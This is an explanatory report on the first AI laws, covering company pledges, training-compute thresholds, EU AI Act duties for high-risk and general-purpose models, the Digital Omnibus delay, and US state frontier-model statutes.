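# The first laws on frontier and high-risk AI: what they require and who resisted them

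## What counts as an AI law, and what existed before the first ones?

Laws on artificial intelligence place duties on the companies that build AI systems, on the organisations that use them, or on both. Older laws already applied to some uses of AI. For example, a bank that turns applicants down because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a program makes the choice. Broad statutes on AI itself are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in the same year Colorado passed a law on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In September 2025, California passed the first US statute on the most capable general-purpose models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. New York and Illinois then passed their own versions, and South Korea and Japan have also passed AI laws. Several of these laws met strong resistance, and Colorado repealed its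 law before it took effect.

### Statutes, pledges and orders

A binding statute is a law adopted by a legislature that imposes duties on people or companies and that a public authority can enforce, usually with fines. It stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court sets it aside. Most of what was called AI regulation before 2024 lacked at least one of these features.

Company pledges lacked nearly all of them. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the promises, using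 what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, since a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it also scored zero, and only one of the eight promises required public reporting. Outsiders therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a company had kept its promises, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

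The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. At a summit in South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each framework was to name the risks the company considered intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA (2024), describes the commitments as voluntary and lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, listed twelve companies with a published policy as of December 2025. These included ten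 of the 16 original signatories; IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were among the six missing.

A company can also publish a pledge and later rewrite it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar protections, and that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. They came to prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strict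 one that the company would not follow in practice. Still, Anthropic was free to make the change. By then California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow this type of document, a plan for assessing and reducing the gravest risks. California calls it a frontier AI framework.

Executive orders are binding, but they rest on powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke them with a signature. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about the largest models they were training or planned to train, and to share the results of safety tests (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

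Agency rules fall between an order and a statute. An agency writes them under authority a law gives it, so they bind companies, but only as far as that law allows. In 2023, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued measures of this kind to regulate generative AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the Chinese system as one of algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments under central control. Agencies also publish guidance, which explains how they interpret a law but adds no new duties.

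### Two designs

AI statutes follow two main designs, and the difference lies in what brings a company within the law.

A use-based law regulates AI systems according to how they affect people. The EU Act classes a system as high-risk if its errors can seriously harm someone's safety, rights or opportunities, for instance in hiring, credit or policing. Colorado's 2024 law focused on consequential decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, education, health care or similar goods. A company's size matters little under these laws. A ten-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications (the "provider" in EU law) has duties, and so does the supermarket chain that uses it (the "deployer"). These laws address discrimination and error, which harm people one at a time and which a rejected applicant may never discover.

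A developer-based law applies to a company because of the model it develops, regardless of how customers use the product. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. These laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a type the laws list, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The supermarket has no duties under them. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the California law.

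The EU Act contains both designs. It has rules on high-risk systems and a chapter on general-purpose models, with stricter duties for a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

The developer-based design was rare at first in US state legislatures. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 33 resembled Colorado's law and only a dozen dealt with the safety of frontier models. Its analysts had expected the Colorado type to dominate, but those bills stalled, while California's frontier bill became law. One likely reason is that a law on a few very large developers, several of which already published safety frameworks, provokes less opposition than one that covers every employer with a hiring tool. Laws on deepfakes (realistic fake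 images, video or audio) and companion chatbots form a further group with narrower aims. Deepfakes were the subject of another 320 bills that year.

### Training compute

A developer-based law needs a way to identify the most capable models, preferably before anyone has used them. Legislators have settled on training compute as the measure, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

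The usual estimate needs only two figures. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. For every token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

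C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends the formula for most cases, and the European Commission (2025) offers it to companies in its guidelines on the AI Act.

Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) that learns from 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13):

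6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is twelve times the EU threshold and a fifth above the American one. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and training runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of that peak. At 40%, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 35 days to do this much computation.

The shortcut is accurate enough for a legal threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues found that it gave 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The Commission accepts any method that comes within 30%. A model's total parameter count can mislead, though, because many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training compute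 would drop to 1.2 × 10^25, just over the European threshold and far below the American one.

The case for compute is mostly practical. A company can calculate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so small firms stay out of scope. It also correlates with ability to some degree, because models with more training compute make better predictions, and better predictions tend to bring broader skills. But Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend it as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

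The link between compute and capability has loosened since they wrote. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Refining a model after its main training run can improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. *Beyond Training*, a paper of September 2026, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass but might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or makes many attempts. It notes that no threshold now in force counts the operations a model performs in use. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind published models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. When a company trains a small model on the outputs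 of a large one, the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute that went into the large one. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Commission, which acknowledges that the correlation has weakened but finds no better measure that regulators can apply before a model's release.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25. How many had passed 10^26 is disputed. Brookings wrote that no current model met the California law's threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim cannot be right, since Llama 3.1 had already come within a factor of three of the threshold. Epoch AI used the known hardware and training time to estimate xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The EU's threshold is easier to change than California's. The EU Act provides for updates as technology develops.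 In California, a state department may recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Who can pass, block or displace a law

The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly in all 27 states. The AI Act is a regulation, so the same text applies throughout the EU, although national authorities enforce much of it.

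In the United States, states can legislate on most subjects, but under the Constitution valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire field. Both are forms of preemption. A milder form, floor preemption, sets a federal minimum and allows stricter state laws, as with the minimum wage. Because Congress has passed no general AI statute, states have had room to regulate AI, and since 2025 politicians in Washington have tried to prevent them from doing so.

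A state bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually with a two-thirds vote, but seldom do, so governors have considerable power over legislation. New York governors have additional influence through the chapter amendment.

*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, explains the procedure. After a bill passes, the governor's office privately negotiates changes with the leaders of both chambers and the bill's sponsors. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill, usually with a memo outlining the changes. The legislature then passes a second bill containing them, and the governor signs that too, mostly between January and March. Until then, the original text is the law. The deal has no legal force, but the group knows of no chapter amendment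 that anyone has stopped.

The changes can be large. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills she received, twice her predecessor's rate. One amended bill would have created a public database of the owners of limited liability companies, but after the negotiations only law enforcement and regulators could see the information. Lawmakers often accept these changes because the alternative is a veto. New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, went through the same process.

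### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

The dates of the state signings follow the National Law Review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act. |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110; President Trump revokes it in January 2025. |
| March 2024 | Utah enacts a law on disclosing the use of AI to consumers. |
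| May 2024 | Colorado enacts its law on high-risk AI, and repeals it in 2026 before it applies. |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments. |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force; its duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025. |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. |
| December 2024 | South Korea's parliament passes the AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026. |
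| May 2025 | Japan's parliament passes a law to promote AI. |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, the first US law on frontier models. |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; the amended version follows in March 2026. |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with most duties starting in 2028. |
| July 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, which is still not law in early December. |

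## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems, and why were the rules delayed?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use can cause. It bans a short list of practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other software alone. The duties for most high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and amended the Act to postpone them to December 2027.

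### The tiers

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. Nobody in the EU may use AI to score people's social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated settings, to manipulate them into seriously harmful decisions, or to build facial-recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. Employers and schools may not use it to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person.

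Article 6, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first applies to products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services such as welfare, credit and insurance; law enforcement; migration and border control; and courts and elections. Only the listed uses count. For example, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a program that rates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not one that assesses only companies. Colorado's 2024 law covered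 many of the same areas.

Some systems are subject only to disclosure rules, most of which have applied since August 2026. A chatbot has to make clear that the user is not talking to a human, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it. Almost all other systems face no requirements. The European Commission (2025) estimates that this group makes up 85% of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the drafting of the Act, before ChatGPT existed.

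### Is a CV-screening tool high-risk?

In the earlier example, a ten-person firm (the provider) sells a program for ranking job applications to a supermarket chain (the deployer). Annex III covers recruitment systems, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists CV screening among the covered uses. Whether Annex III covers the program depends on the purpose the provider gives for it, and the provider has to settle this before it sells the first copy.

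Software that only assists a recruiter can still be high-risk, though many vendors stress that the recruiter makes the final decision. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that presents the "top 5 candidates" is high-risk even if recruiters can override every score, because its ranking is a main basis for their decision.

A provider can still claim an exception if its system poses no significant risk of harm. Article 6 allows this in four cases:

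- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Systems that profile people cannot use any of these exceptions. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as performance at work. A program that ranks job applicants by their CVs is almost certainly profiling them.

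The European Commission has published examples from recruitment:

| What the tool does | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk |
| Turns an applicant's records and online activity into a risk score | High-risk, and a case of profiling |
| Files CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
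| Confirms a lawyer's bar membership with the official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Exempt |
| Helps an applicant rewrite a CV | Outside Annex III |
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job advertisement | Outside Annex III |

A small difference in function can determine whether a system is high-risk. A searchable CV database is exempt, but a tool that searches the same database and produces a shortlist is high-risk. A firm can't avoid this classification by splitting its program into modules that look harmless. If the modules together influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

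The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the documentation to any authority that asks. An authority that disagrees can order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it mislabelled the system to avoid the rules. The guidelines are not binding, so courts may eventually classify some systems differently.

### What the provider has to do

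The firm starts with risk management. It has to identify how the program could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The obvious danger with a CV tool is discrimination, because a model trained on past hiring decisions may learn to mark down women, or people who took time off to raise children. The firm has to reduce such risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat this process for as long as the program is on the market. Article 9, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, also requires the firm to test the program before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. The Act gives no figures for these thresholds, such as how far the success rates of men and women may differ.

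Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, among other criteria listed by the law firm CMS. The provider must also check its data for bias. It can find out whether the program disadvantages an ethnic minority only if it knows which applicants belong to that minority, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The Act permits its use as a last resort. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, strictly control access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. At first only providers of high-risk systems could rely on this permission, but the Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models.

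The firm must also write technical documentation showing how it built and tested the program and why the program meets the requirements. A business of this size may use a simplified form. The program must automatically log events as it runs, so that someone can later trace what happened to an application. The firm must also give customers instructions that explain how accurate the program is and where it tends to fail.

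The design must allow human oversight. A recruiter should be able to understand the program's limits, notice when something is wrong, and disregard or reverse its ranking. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A design requirement may do little to prevent this. A recruiter who has 2,000 applications and the program's top five has little reason to read the other 1,995. The Commission's examples include a background-check tool whose output largely decides who advances, despite formal human review.

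Before sale, the program must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets all these requirements. For some biometric systems, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. Article 43, in the European Commission's edition, requires only an internal check for recruitment and the other areas of Annex III. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the steps. The program's provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in the EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

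So no outsider has to examine the CV tool before it reaches the market. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other areas of Annex III if internal checks protect people poorly.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, gives the supermarket a shorter list of duties. It must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the program. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the program and inform the firm and the authorities.

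The employer also has to tell applicants that the program helps decide about them. If it uses a high-risk system on its existing staff, for instance to decide on promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their rights can demand an explanation, but the Act does not entitle them to a new decision. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the explanation has to cover the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

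Public employers must also register their use of the system, which is voluntary for private companies according to the law firm Steptoe, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Before first use, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. This assessment requirement also applies to private companies that provide public services, and to lenders and insurers for certain systems, but not to a supermarket hiring cashiers.

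Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This may apply to a company that asks a general chatbot to rank its job applicants. The chatbot's developer must then give the company documentation and technical help, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

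### Fines

A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, the limit is €15 million or 3%, according to *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small businesses. For breaching the high-risk duties, a supermarket chain with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, and the software firm, with a turnover of €2 million, could face up to €60,000.

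### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had expected a deal in late April 2026, but Mondaq reported that they still disagreed over AI in regulated products. They reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the member states did so on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July.

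| Duties | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclosure by chatbots and for deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Technical marking of AI-generated content, for generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
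| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a firm that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. Frequent updates will bring many programs under the law sooner, but how large a change must be to end the exemption is open to dispute. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

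Negotiators added the ban on AI for intimate images to the Commission's proposal after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women on a large scale around the turn of the year. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended for either purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters and refusal training. Users break the rules if they use a system to make such material, even if they have to trick a well-protected one, but not if they use a badly protected system for something else.

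Other changes reduced companies' duties. Employers and software firms must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Concessions for small businesses now also apply to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets.

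Enforcement became more centralized. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect premises in the EU and impose fines. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the ten-person firm.

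### Missing standards or political pressure?

Officially, the rules were delayed because companies lacked the means to comply. The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a provider who follows these standards complies with the law. For a CV tool, a standard could explain how to test for bias and what the logs should contain. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The Omnibus also cites late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission was partly at fault, because Article 6 required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 and it did not publish its draft until 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the duties were to start.

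The lack of standards would have caused real problems in some areas. Without standards or official substitutes for them, the maker of a facial-recognition system cannot use the internal check and has to go to a notified body. Similarly, some manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment of their products only if they apply standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The CV firm assesses itself either way, but without standards it has less assurance that an authority will agree with its assessment.

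Critics attribute the delay to lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop". The Commission ruled out a pause within days, but proposed one four months later. The US government was also applying pressure. Vice President JD Vance had attacked European AI regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, and in November the *Financial Times* reported that EU officials had been in contact with the Trump administration about adjusting the Act. In an open letter that month, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

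This pressure is well documented, but its effect is harder to establish. The standards were already late when the companies wrote their letter. The result also fits American interests rather poorly, since the duties on general-purpose models, which fall largely on US companies, were not delayed, and the AI Office gained powers over products such as ChatGPT. European manufacturers did better, as machinery was permanently removed from the Act's direct regime. Missing standards cannot explain that change, and the reason given in the Omnibus is the overlap with existing machinery law.

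Legislators could also have delayed fewer duties. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that a program ranks them, or to appoint a trained person to supervise it, but these duties moved to December 2027 with the rest. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. They also opposed the Commission's plan to abolish registration for systems that providers had declared exempt, and legislators kept registration in a shorter form.

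Parliament and the member states also stopped tying the start of the duties to the missing standards, which were the official reason for the delay. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started some months after standards or other support became available, and at the latest in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for products. The legislators made these latest dates fixed. Companies can now plan with certainty, but the dates will not change if the standards are ready early or late. The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the rules on biometrics and products but a weaker one for hiring software, and postponing every duty at once was a political choice.

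Until December 2027, a job applicant whom a program ranks last has to rely on older laws against hiring discrimination and older data protection rules that restrict important decisions made without any human involvement.

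## What does the EU AI Act require of companies that build general-purpose models?

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. Unlike the postponed high-risk rules, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

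### A late addition

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, but general-purpose models have many uses, such as writing poems, ranking job applicants and finding software flaws. Member states added general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, but left the details for later. The European Parliament proposed specific duties for the developers of these models in June 2023.

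In November 2023, when negotiators were close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for models. In a joint paper they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They wanted developers to publish descriptions of their models' abilities and limits and to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Industrial policy also played a part. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were among the few European companies building large models, and both lobbied against the rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs.

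Parliament's negotiators replied that if a model's developer had no duties, companies that built on it, such as a ten-person firm making a hiring tool, would have to answer for flaws they could neither see nor fix. The December 2023 deal kept binding duties but let developers comply by following codes of practice. It also reserved the strictest duties for models above a threshold that, at the time, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded, and that no European model came near.

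### Duties for every model

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The ten-person firm could therefore adapt an OpenAI model to read CVs without taking on OpenAI's duties.

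Two of the four duties in Article 53 concern documentation. The developer must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.

The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, for example with a website file listing pages that crawlers should avoid. Developers must detect and respect these opt-outs. According to a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble), this duty applies wherever the training took place, though some copyright lawyers doubt that a recital can extend EU copyright law to training outside the EU.

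The developer must also publish a summary of its training data. The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to a recital cited in the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that developers have to list the websites that supplied the most data. If they keep training a model after its release, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A newspaper may learn from the summary that its site was a major source, but the summary will rarely show whether a developer used a particular novel.

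Developers who release a model under a free and open licence do not have to provide the two kinds of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still meet the copyright duties. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The 10^25 presumption

The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

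A developer usually knows early that a model will cross the training-compute threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. In the notification, it can include evidence that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. Under the guidelines, this evidence should concern the model's capabilities, such as actual or expected benchmark results. The stricter duties still apply unless the Commission accepts the argument.

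This defence should become easier to make as the best models improve. The first section's example, a model that activates a tenth of its trillion parameters at a time, took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. It would have been among the largest models in the world in 2023, but in late 2026 its developer could plausibly show that it falls well short of the most advanced ones.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's abilities and number of users. A company can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons.

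### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. The developer also has to secure the model and its physical infrastructure, since a thief who copies the weights can remove any safeguards.

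Finally, it must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. As of July 2025, only the EU and China required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

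### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave many details unspecified, including how thorough an evaluation must be and what counts as "undue delay". Independent experts answered these questions in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and civil society. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers, and a chapter on safety and security only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

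A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess and manage risks, and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with risk levels it has defined in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

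The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

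Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments and has the same weakness, because each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. But under the Code, a regulator sees the company's reasoning and can challenge it. The public sees less, since companies only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps reduce systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

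### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Anthropic praised the Code for promoting transparency and safety. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, and that some provisions might expose trade secrets or depart from EU copyright law. Mistral signed even though it had fought binding rules in 2023 and had joined the call to pause the Act in the same month the Code appeared.

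Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and called the copyright chapter overreach. It therefore has to prove in its own way that it complies with the copyright and transparency rules.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint is partly right, since the Act sets no five-day deadline and does not make outside evaluators compulsory. But companies need some such detail to know what "adequate" protection means, and Meta is still bound by the Act's vaguer text. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, and the Commission did not explain why. The Act still applies to any model Chinese developers offer in the EU.

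### What the AI Office has done

During the first year, the AI Office could not compel anyone to comply. It held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred method. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of the same size.

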